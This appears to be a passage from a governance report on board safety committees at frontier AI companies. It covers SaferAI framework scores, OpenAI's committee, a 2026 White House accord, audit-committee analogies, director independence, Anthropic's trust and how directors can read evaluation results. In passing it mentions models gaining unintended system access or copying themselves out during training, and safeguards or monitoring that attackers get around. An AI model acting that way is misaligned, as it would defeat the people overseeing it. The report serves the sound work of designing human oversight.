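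Later proposals treat the committee as one part of a larger system. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, based its criteria for scoring companies' safety frameworks on *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). The criteria give credit for a board risk committee, a management risk committee, an executive risk officer, a central risk team and internal auditors, and separate credit for an oversight body outside the board. A 2025 proposal by Gomez and colleagues focuses on the auditors who would supply such a committee with evidence. On this view, a committee appointed without the rest of the system would have no evidence to review.

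In 2026 the National Law Review, a legal publication, suggested that Congress could require frontier AI companies to have an independent board committee, keep specified controls, and commission independent assessments whose results go to the committee. Regulators would set minimum standards for the auditors and the tests. The rationale is that a duty to have working controls and independent checks should stay useful longer than a list of technical safeguards, which could soon be obsolete. This holds only if regulators also define what counts as a working control, which would again require technical detail.

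### What twelve frameworks promised

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* provides the best evidence on how many companies have such committees. It scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. A score of 0% means the company's framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% means it barely acknowledges it, and 90% means it covers it excellently. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed every score.

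On oversight by a board risk committee, OpenAI and Naver scored 90% and Anthropic scored 25%. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI each scored 10% or less. G42 scored 90% on a different criterion, for having a risk committee of managers. Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored above zero for an additional oversight body outside the board. Anthropic scored 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind scored 10% for an unclear reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

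A high score on this criterion is a poor guide to the rest of a company's governance. Naver scored 90% on it, but only 10% for reporting risks to senior managers and directors and 0% for internal audit. Its overall governance score was 18%, slightly below the median of 20%. OpenAI also scored 0% for internal audit. Anthropic had no dedicated committee, but it scored 75% for its reports to senior management and the board, and its overall governance score of 49% was the highest of the twelve companies. Larkfield's directors would probably learn more about risks under Anthropic's arrangements than under Naver's, though they would have less formal power.

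Short texts can also score highly. OpenAI's 90% rests on a few sentences about reviewing and reversing decisions, which don't cover the committee's size, budget or meetings. The researchers acknowledge that they assessed whether a framework describes a practice, and could not tell whether the practice is any good. A company could describe a committee that seldom meets. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped to write G42's framework, which matters more for G42's 90% than for the finding about board committees.

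Some of the scores are out of date. Anthropic's is based on its May 2025 policy, which has since been replaced. The scores also cover only the frameworks, so they leave out other documents, such as the conditions that two attorneys general attached to OpenAI's restructuring. In September 2026, four of the nine low scorers (Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) promised the White House that they would each have an independent board committee.

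### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee is the most fully documented one at a frontier AI company, and its design has changed considerably since 2024. Its history starts with a crisis over control of the company. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, recounts that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and that he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

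The new board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), it was led by directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who joined the board in June, became the tenth member.

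Six of these ten people worked for OpenAI, including its chief executive. Their first task was to evaluate the company's processes and safeguards within 90 days, so the heads of the safety teams were reviewing systems they operated. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and OpenAI promised to publish an update on the ones it adopted. The committee was closer to a management working group with directors on it than to a body that oversees management. It still had some use because its members understood the models, but none of them could easily have told the chief executive that his safeguards were inadequate and then discussed the matter without him.

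OpenAI changed its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, after the committee's 90-day review. Sam Altman and the other employees left it. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had recently joined the board, became chair, and Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman stayed on. OpenAI described the new committee as an independent oversight committee of the board. Management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed.

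The next change came from outside. OpenAI was converting its business into a public benefit corporation, and it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the plan, because both supervise charities and OpenAI's parent was one. On 28 October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that she would not object, subject to conditions. The agreement with California had similar terms. In Delaware's version:

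- The committee belongs to the nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and oversees safety and security at the company and the businesses it controls.
- It can require safeguards, and can go as far as halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- Its chair sits on the foundation's board and may not sit on the company's, but may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

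The clause about thresholds gives the committee more power than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. If Larkfield had a similar clause, the committee could hold back its new model because of the Portuguese filter, even if the model passed every test in the safety framework. A framework lists only the dangers the company foresaw, so someone needs the authority to act on the others. The drawback is that staff who have met every written requirement can't be certain that they may launch.

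It isn't publicly known whether the committee has ever used this power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had halted or altered a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell a committee that has never objected from one that has obtained many improvements. OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee reviewed and delayed each year without revealing anything about the models.

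Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. He had previously worked at OpenAI and been a trustee of Anthropic's trust. Unusually for a new company director, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

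Christiano added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. OpenAI's committee is hard to judge by that standard because outsiders can see almost none of its work, although its legal powers are public and strong and its membership has shifted from mostly employees to directors with relevant knowledge.

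### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It was voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, whose wording Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces:

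1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company corrects any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
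4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" oversees the other layers, receives reports from the teams and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company remedies the problems they identify.

The layers correspond closely to the Code's four responsibilities. The accord is more definite than the Code in one respect, because under it the overseer can't be a body outside the board. The committee must also "ensure" that the company solves the problems, which is a stronger duty than to "oversee" the work. Taken literally, this would make the directors responsible for repairing Larkfield's Portuguese filter as well as for asking about it.

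The National Law Review notes that the accord creates no penalties or supervising agency, sets no qualifications for auditors, and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. The accord also doesn't specify how the committee should work or what it must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. Nothing in the four layers requires the committee to approve a release, so a company could comply fully even if its committee read the reports, asked for repairs and let the launch go ahead before they were made.

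On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each company "will aim to have" the independent committee meet by then to review its compliance with the accord.

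The board's part is the weakest of these commitments, because the companies committed to the standards but will only aim to hold the meeting. Oddly, the auditor starts a month before the company must settle the standards for the audit, and before the committee needs to have met. Management will probably choose the auditor and write the contract. The committee is unlikely to have an audit report to discuss at its first meeting, so it could review the contract instead, including what the auditor may test, whom the auditor may talk to and who can end the contract.

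### The audit committee as a model

American law already answers such questions in detail for company accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. An accounting professor chaired Enron's audit committee, so having an expert on the committee was evidently not enough. The act gave audit committees at listed companies specific powers and duties, most of which have no counterpart in the accord.

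| Subject | Audit committee under Sarbanes-Oxley | Committee under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | The committee appoints, pays and oversees the auditor, who reports to it | The company "partners with" an auditor, and the committee receives the reports |
| Members | May not take consulting or advisory fees from the company or be affiliated with it | "Independent", without a definition |
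| Complaints | The committee must set up a channel, including an anonymous one for employees | No provision |
| Money | The company must pay for the auditor and for any advisers the committee needs | No provision |
| Standards | Public rules on accounts and audits, and a federal body that inspects audit firms | Standards that the companies will develop together |
| Publication | The auditor's opinion appears in the annual report | No duty to publish |
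| Non-compliance | Stock exchanges may not list the company's shares | No penalty |

The rule on appointing the auditor matters most. Suppose Larkfield's outside evaluator reports that the monitoring system misses a third of the attacks he tried. The chief executive thinks the attacks were unrealistic and wants to hire a different firm next year. If the chief executive controls the contract, the evaluator knows this while writing his report, and may describe the attacks as "challenging" and the result as "an area for improvement". If the committee controls the contract, the chief executive has to persuade its three directors that the test was unfair. He may be right, and the directors can pay for another opinion to find out.

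The analogy with the audit committee has limits. Financial auditors check last year's accounts against rules that thousands of other firms also apply, whereas evaluators of AI models have to judge what might happen next year, using methods that specialists still dispute. Few organisations can do this work, so a committee that rejects one evaluator may not find another. The audit committee is also no model for stopping a dangerous product, because it has no say over what the company sells. Its job is to make sure that the information other people act on is reliable.

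Critics of Sarbanes-Oxley have long complained about its cost, particularly that of having auditors test internal controls. For a frontier AI company, this expense is small compared with the price of a training run. A more serious worry is that a clean audit opinion reassures directors too much. Bank boards had clean opinions before the 2008 financial crisis. Similarly, an AI evaluator's statement that "controls are operating as intended" could be accurate at a company whose controls address the wrong danger.

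The power to hire and dismiss the auditor would be the easiest rule in the table to copy, because it takes only a sentence in the committee's charter and doesn't depend on new law or agreed science. The anonymous channel for complaints would be nearly as easy. Public standards for the audits themselves will take years, and until they exist, a statement that a company has "passed" will be only as credible as the evaluator who makes it.

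### What the six signatories have in place

Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are listed in the United States, so each must have an independent audit committee of the kind just described. Each could extend that committee's mandate to the accord or create a new committee. Meta has had to create a separate committee before, under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission over its handling of users' data. The settlement required the company, then called Facebook, to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and protected the members from easy removal. Regulators have thus already used a board committee to deal with a risk that falls mainly on people outside the company, though that order was binding.

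Nvidia is unusual because most of its revenue comes from chips, and its audit committee has many other matters to consider. The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and that work is a small part of Nvidia's business. A committee of Nvidia's board could fulfil the promise in much less time than one at OpenAI would need, which might be proportionate.

Elon Musk gave the sixth signature, for xAI, in September, but the companies in CNA's report of the December meeting include SpaceX, his rocket company, and not xAI, so it is unclear which company's board is meant. If the committee belongs to SpaceX's board, its members will have power over the whole group, but they will also have rockets and satellites on their agenda. Harrow's audit committee had the same difficulty with Larkfield.

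OpenAI has two candidate committees for the accord. The Safety and Security Committee has the legal power and the relevant members, but it belongs to the foundation's board. The company's own board has an audit committee, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reported in July 2026 that Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY Mellon, would chair it. A company that expected to list its shares would need an audit committee anyway. The Safety and Security Committee is the better choice for the accord because its members can halt a release if an auditor's report alarms them. The audit committee's experience with auditors would still be useful, and the two could share the reports.

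Anthropic's main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company and its board and whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined it in July. Under the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). The seven founders control most other shareholder votes because together they hold 50.1% of the voting power.

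The trust can't serve as the accord's fourth layer because it isn't a board committee. It has power over who sits on the board, and it works slowly. If an auditor found in March that Anthropic's monitoring had failed, the trustees could replace directors who ignored the finding, but someone on the board would first have to receive the finding and decide what to do. A committee would therefore complement the trust, and trustees who choose most of the directors could make sure that some of them were suited to committee work.

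Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Under the rules that implement Sarbanes-Oxley, a newly listed company's audit committee needs one independent member at listing, a majority within 90 days and only independent members within a year. Anthropic's audit committee could therefore comply with these rules and still include a director with ties to the company on 31 January 2027, the date by which the accord's independent committee is supposed to have met.

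## Independence from management, founders and investors

The White House accord requires an "independent" board committee but leaves each company to decide what the word means. At a frontier AI company, executives, a controlling shareholder or the prospect of making money can sway a director's judgement. A director may be free of one of these influences but subject to the other two.

### Three kinds of independence

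A director is independent of management if they don't work for the executives, aren't related to them and don't rely on them for income. Larkfield's retired auditor qualifies, so she can call a safety report inadequate without risking her salary or a contract.

Independence from controlling shareholders concerns who can remove a director. Suppose Larkfield's founders hold 55% of the votes. The former hospital director on its board has never worked for them, but they elected her and can vote her out. If she opposes a launch that both founders want, she may lose her seat.

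A director is independent of the company's financial success if she gains little when the company does well. The investor on Larkfield's board lacks this independence, although her fund has a contractual right to the seat and the founders can't remove her. In the earlier example of an early release, the fund's 40% share would gain it $40 million against an expected loss of $8 million. She may therefore vote for early release even without pressure from the founders.

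Directors' independence from the company's financial success matters more when the company could harm outsiders than it does in ordinary business. Owning shares gives directors the same interest in honest accounts as other shareholders, but it doesn't align their interests with those of patients whose hospital loses its computers.

### What the rules test

American stock exchanges mainly test independence from management. Under Nasdaq's listing rules, the board has to decide that a director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgement. Some facts rule a director out automatically:

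- The company has employed the director in the past three years, or a close relative has been one of its executive officers in that time.
- The director or a close relative has received more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of the past three years, not counting fees for serving on the board.
- The director is a partner, executive or controlling shareholder of a business that trades with the company, and the payments in a year exceed 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more.

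The New York Stock Exchange has similar rules with different thresholds. Neither exchange disqualifies a director merely for owning a large number of shares. The rule for audit committees is stricter, but federal regulators still generally accept a non-executive who holds up to 10% of the voting shares.

The EU Code's standard for outside evaluators also rules out financial dependence on the company. The Code sets no such standard for overseers, and companies couldn't simply apply the evaluators' standard to directors. Companies normally pay their directors, so arguably all of them would fail it.

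Under the accord, listed signatories will most likely use the exchange test, since they already apply it. That would allow a partner in a large venture fund to sit on the committee, and perhaps chair it.

### A founder with most of the votes

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has long held a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. That majority lets him elect the board, so every outside director on a Meta safety committee could pass Nasdaq's independence test and still owe their seat to the person they oversee.

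The exchanges treat a company as "controlled" if one person or group holds more than half the votes for electing directors. Controlled companies don't need a board with a majority of independent directors, or independent committees for pay and nominations, but they still need an independent audit committee.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. For years it had resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. Outside shareholders can embarrass Meta's founder, but they can't outvote him because he holds most of the votes. The episode doesn't show whether Meta's directors raised the same concerns in private.

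SpaceX, which owns xAI, has a similar problem. The Straits Times reported that SpaceX's listing in June concentrated power with Elon Musk. If the accord's committee belongs to SpaceX's board, its members will oversee a chief executive who has great influence over whether they keep their seats.

Founder control can also help safety. A founder who worries about a model can accept a costly delay that other shareholders would oppose, because nobody can dismiss him for it. But a committee is most useful when the founder is wrong, and he can then use his votes against it. Meta's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission partly addresses this problem by requiring a supermajority to remove members of the privacy committee.

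### Directors with shares or contracts

Listed companies commonly pay outside directors partly in shares. Small holdings probably do little harm, but the timing of a payment can matter more than its size. Suppose Larkfield gives the former hospital director options worth $1 million if the company lists its shares this autumn and nothing otherwise. She then has a strong reason to avoid a delay in September. Shares that she couldn't sell until five years after leaving the board would give her a reason to care about a later disaster.

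The exchange test can also miss large business ties. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 5% of that is about $1.7 billion. The chief executive of a customer that had spent $1.5 billion on Anthropic's models in those months could therefore sit on Anthropic's board as an independent director. The other directors could decide that the relationship was too close, but the 5% rule wouldn't require them to.

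A director's ties to a customer can be a problem for a safety committee even if the customer's contract is tiny compared with Larkfield's revenue. For example, a hospital chain that has planned its year around Larkfield's next model wants the release on time. Its chief executive could be a useful director because she knows what hospitals need and how attacks hurt them, but she should stay off the committee, or at least leave the room when it discusses that model.

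### A committee the chief executive can replace

Under the charter proposed earlier, only Larkfield's full board can appoint or remove committee members, which takes three of its five votes. The chief executive has his own vote and his co-founder's, so he only has to persuade the investor. If the committee delays a launch that all three want, they can replace its members that same day with directors more likely to approve it.

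The founders could also remove directors. In Delaware, holders of a majority of the votes can usually do this without giving a reason, and often in writing without a meeting. The committee's charter would not prevent it, since it governs only the committee.

The threat of removal may change how committee members act long before anyone is removed. If no member has ever been removed, the chief executive may respect the committee, or its members may have learned which objections to avoid. Fixed terms, a supermajority vote for removal and a public statement of reasons would all make removal harder. OpenAI has moved its committee to the board of its nonprofit parent, so the directors of the business can't replace the members. Anthropic has instead given people with no financial stake in the company the power to choose most of its directors.

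### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 with five trustees (Anthropic, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Under the original plan, the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Each increase would come after a period of time or when the company reached certain milestones.

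Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. Other appointees include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who joined in January 2026; and Ben Bernanke. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of Cuéllar's appointment. This gives the company some influence over who joins, but not the final decision. Trustees serve one-year terms.

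The trust's power over Anthropic's board comes from a single share of Class T stock, a class created for this purpose. According to the company's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, this stock carries no right to profits and generally no vote on other shareholder matters, so the trustees can't vote on a merger as ordinary shareholders can.

Anthropic's board has seven members, and the trust elects four of them. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in 2026. The founders Dario and Daniela Amodei sit on the board, as does Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, which invested in Anthropic. The other four, Narasimhan, Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps and Chris Liddell, are the trust's directors.

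The founders choose the other three directors. Their 50.1% of the general vote comes from a single Class F share held by Founder LLC, a company they own together. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so any four of the seven can decide how it votes. Dario Amodei can't control Anthropic alone, as a founder with most of the votes could, but he needs only three other founders to agree with him.

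The founders have a large financial stake in the company's success. Together they held about 1.7 billion ordinary shares at the end of September, worth roughly $141 billion at the offering price of $83, or $20 billion each. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each of them about $4 billion. Even the pledged equity gives them some incentive to raise the share price, because the charities would receive more.

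Anthropic's structure combines founders, who know the business and have a great deal to gain, with trustees, who have no such stake. Public shareholders can't outvote either group (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

Because the trust can elect a majority of the directors, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and may skip some of the usual independence requirements. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee for nominations and corporate governance. The exemption applies whether the controlling party is a trust meant to restrain managers or a founder who runs the company.

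Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust elected both, so the founders can't remove them from the board in an ordinary vote. This is probably the strongest protection any of the six signatories has given directors on such a committee, though two people is a small number for the amount of work.

### What the trust can and can't do

Suppose the trustees learn that Dario Amodei plans to release a model in a week and that the company's own tests show it is dangerous. Besides giving advice, they could act only through the four directors they elect.

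If those four agree with the trustees, they have the majority needed to halt the release or replace the chief executive. If they don't, the trustees can remove them and elect others. The new directors would need to call a meeting and understand the evidence before voting. This might take days if the trustees already had candidates in mind, and several weeks if they didn't.

The trustees would also need to hear about the tests in time. The share structure doesn't guarantee this, because it lets them elect directors but doesn't entitle them to see test results. It is better suited to choosing good directors in advance than to intervening in an emergency.

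There are several ways to change or get around the arrangement:

- **A shareholder override.** The 2023 design let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trust gained power.
- **The founders and the employees.** According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.
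- **The founders' departure.** If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a transition of 450 days begins. Anthropic then cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, as International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports. Once the Class F share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so outsiders will need longer to replace them.
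- **A new holder of the Class T stock.** If the stock passes to somebody who isn't bound by Anthropic's mission, directors must still follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

The override by founders and employees matters most at present. Critics of the original design worried that a large investor could gather enough shares to abolish the trust. That is now much harder, because Amazon and Google hold Class N shares without votes and other shareholders together have only 49.9% of the general vote. The trust would be weakest in a dispute over a dangerous but profitable model, which is the kind of dispute Anthropic created it for. The trustees would be opposing founders who wanted to release the model and employees whose shares might lose value if it were held back. Employees might also side with the trustees, especially if the safety staff had raised the alarm.

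### The Oversight Board's conditions

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos belong to Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), they argue that overseers need the power to make binding decisions, funding the company can't withdraw, and control over their own membership. They also want members from many parts of the world, standards the company can't change for convenience, and published reasons for each decision.

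Anthropic's trust has been praised as innovative but criticised for secrecy. In July 2026 its governing agreement wasn't public, and shareholders' powers to override the trust were described as "little-understood". Anthropic addressed some of these concerns in an October filing that described the share classes.

| Condition | Meta's Oversight Board | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Binding decisions | On whether a post stays up, but not on Meta's policies | On who fills four board seats, but not on releases |
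| Secure funding | Meta pays into a trust and can't take the money back | Trustees have no stake in the company, but the terms of the trust's funding aren't clear |
| Control of membership | Members select new members, whom separate trustees appoint | Trustees select new trustees after consulting Anthropic |
| Length of term | Three years | One year |
| Published reasons | More than 200 published decisions | No regular account of its decisions |

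Who funds an overseer and who controls its membership are sound tests of its independence. Larkfield's Safety Council, which the chief executive could dissolve at any time, would fail both. The one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees are a weakness, because a trustee who upsets colleagues or the company may not be reappointed. Longer, staggered terms would have no downside for Anthropic.

The comparison is weaker on binding decisions. Meta can restore a post if the Oversight Board finds that removing it was wrong, and a bad ruling affects one post. An AI company can't recover weights that people have already downloaded. Yoshino and Lemos report that Meta has adopted about 75% of the Oversight Board's more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. That figure comes from the Oversight Board's own count, and it doesn't show how much Meta gave up by adopting them. The Oversight Board also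 doesn't decide whether Meta may launch a product, which would be the closest equivalent to deciding whether to release a model.

Even so, the trust could immediately adopt one of the Oversight Board's practices. If the trustees published each year which directors they had elected, why, and what advice the company had rejected, outsiders could begin to judge whether the trustees use their independence.

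### Tallarita's objection

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that any such arrangement can manage catastrophic risk. He made his case in the Harvard Business Review in late 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive and then lost the struggle that followed. His argument, as Board Agenda summarised it, runs roughly as follows:

1. A company that is serious about a social goal can't rely on ordinary corporate governance. It has to limit the power of both investors and executives.
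2. Even an inventive structure will struggle to hold back the profit motive. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the result "amoral drift", and nobody has yet designed a structure that reliably prevents it.
3. Independence isn't enough. Directors who are free of investors and executives still need a reason to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny or suitable incentives.
4. The best hope for private governance is to make safety profitable, and that may not be possible.
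5. Directors need "cognitive distance", meaning that they see the risks differently from the people who build the models. A board full of AI experts may have too little of it, and so may one full of conventional business people.
6. If an AI system becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a board to pull the plug.
7. Corporate governance can therefore help for a time, but it can't replace government regulation of catastrophic risk in the long run.

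Whether the premise about amoral drift holds depends on how the drift happens. In Hart and Zingales's account, a buyer offers shareholders more than the company is worth with its social goal in place. Each small shareholder accepts because one refusal wouldn't change the result, and the new owner then drops the goal. Anthropic has largely closed this route. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company told investors its structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover offer harder.

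But commercial pressure can also come from suppliers. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing and a private sale of shares brought in about $105 billion more. Anthropic could therefore afford to hold back a model for several months, particularly as it would still be selling the older ones, but it probably couldn't afford several years without growth. Even a trustee with no shares would have to take that into account, because Anthropic couldn't pursue its mission if it went bankrupt.

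Tallarita argues convincingly that independence isn't enough. Trustees without a stake in the company have no financial reason to approve a dangerous release, but they also lose nothing if they don't do the reading. Publishing the reasons for their decisions would help, because trustees who expect outsiders to examine their work have a motive to do it well.

His claim that a board would act too late is the most doubtful of the premises, because it holds for only some catastrophes. Directors have time to refuse the release of a model that can attack hospitals, but they might have no time to act if a model copied itself out of the company during training. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 shows that a company can stop after a serious warning, but not that its directors can make it stop.

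Tallarita returned to the subject in November 2026, after Anthropic's filing. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, he and Frazier (2026) discuss what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

### Why regulation still needs a board

Tallarita's conclusion is narrower than his premises suggest. He accepts that good corporate governance can help during a transition, so he disagrees only with people who think it is sufficient, and few of the researchers who propose board committees think that.

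Defenders of board oversight reply that it complements regulation. Yoshino and Lemos call legislation necessary but too slow, because companies have moved to the next generation of models by the time lawmakers have dealt with the last one. Boards can also act where it is unclear whether the law applies. Lawyers dispute, for example, whether the EU's AI Act covers tests inside the company. A board can use its judgement to act on a danger that no legislator foresaw, while a regulator usually has to cite a rule.

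Another reply is that regulators need someone inside the company they can hold responsible. Suppose the AI Office asks Larkfield why 40 unvetted customers had access to its model. An official can't search every account or attend every product meeting, so the answer depends on whether someone in the company had a duty to ask the same question earlier, the power to demand the records and the authority to correct the problem. If the founders control everyone who might have asked, the official will hear only the founders' version of events.

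California already penalises large developers for breaking their own published frameworks, and the EU Code is built around frameworks that companies write themselves. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. It gave the twelve companies a median overall score of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance. Governance had the largest gap between what the typical company promised and what at least one competitor had already promised, so companies could improve it without waiting for new science.

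The danger is that lawmakers will accept a safety committee as a reason not to regulate. Vonk argues that Anthropic has deliberately disabled shareholder oversight, which leaves oversight to governments. That understates the role of Anthropic's trust, but it is a fair warning about companies that have no such trust and whose founders control the votes. Congress faced a smaller version of this problem with company accounts, and in 2002 it wrote an independence test for audit committees into law. It could do the same for safety committees, with limits on members' financial stakes and on a founder's power to remove them.

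## The technical competence of directors

A director can be independent of the founders, investors and customers and still be unable to tell a good safety report from a bad one. Larkfield's retired auditor can spot a suspicious invoice in minutes, but if the head of safety reports that the new model "scored 15% on the exploit tests", she can't tell whether that result is reassuring or alarming.

### One page of results

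Directors have to know enough to question a page like the one below, though they don't have to run tests or build filters. Larkfield's head of safety might send such a page to the committee before a launch.

| What Larkfield measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts in which the model, with its safeguards off, found and exploited an unknown flaw in a copy of a hospital system | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| The same test on the previous model | 0 of 20 |
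| Threshold for the second tier | 25% |
| Attack requests that the filter blocked | 990 of 1,000 (99%) |
| Conclusion | "Below the second tier, with effective safeguards" |

The conclusion could be wrong even if every number on the page is accurate, because twenty attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate anywhere between about 3% and 38% could plausibly have produced 3 successes in 20, and the 25% threshold lies inside that range. With 30 successes in 200 attempts, the range would have narrowed to roughly 10% to 21%. The auditor knows about sampling from her own work, so she could ask for the range as well as the score.

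The three successes prove that the model can do this. The 17 failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a test tool may have crashed, the model may have refused to take part, or the testers may have written poor instructions. The appendices to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) require signatories to give testers the staff and engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Signatories must also draw out the model's abilities at least as skilfully as the attackers they are worried about. If four of Larkfield's 17 failures were crashes, the true count could be as high as 7 of 20, or 35%, which is over the threshold. The test may also overstate what the model could do in a real hospital, because a copy of a hospital system has no staff who notice strange activity.

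The threshold means that Larkfield will restrict the model to vetted customers once it succeeds in a quarter of attempts, not that the company accepts a 25% chance of an attack. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times, with a 15% chance each time, has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.85¹⁰). A model below the threshold may already be useful to a patient attacker. Somebody chose the 25% figure, and the former hospital director doesn't need any statistics to ask why it isn't 5%.

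If the filter lets through 1% of attack requests, someone who tries 200 variations has an 87% chance of getting one through. But if Larkfield closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance per account falls to about 5%. So a director should ask what happens after a request is blocked, and who wrote the 1,000 test requests. If staff wrote them in an afternoon, the 99% is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop an attacker who learns from each refusal. The Code requires signatories to test safeguards against people trying to defeat them, and to consider how likely the safeguards are to weaken later.

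In the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety margin in Measure 4.1 covers uncertainties that include improvements in the model after the test, safeguards that attackers get around, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The last of these is especially useful to directors without a technical background. They can ask what Larkfield predicted about its previous model and what customers then managed to do with it, which is the kind of comparison between forecasts and results that auditors ordinarily make.

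Directors can also read raw samples from evaluations. A signatory's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a comparison with human performance where that applies. Larkfield's committee could read the same samples, and would probably learn more from twenty minutes with a transcript in which the model breaks into a hospital system than from another chart.

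Directors need to know what to ask about published results. GPT-6 Astra's attack through two previously unknown vulnerabilities shows that the model is capable of such an attack, so a director should ask how many runs it took, what they cost, and whether the safeguards on the public version would have stopped it. Since Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, she should ask which other safeguard would catch an attack that monitoring missed, and whether anyone has tested that safeguard on its own.

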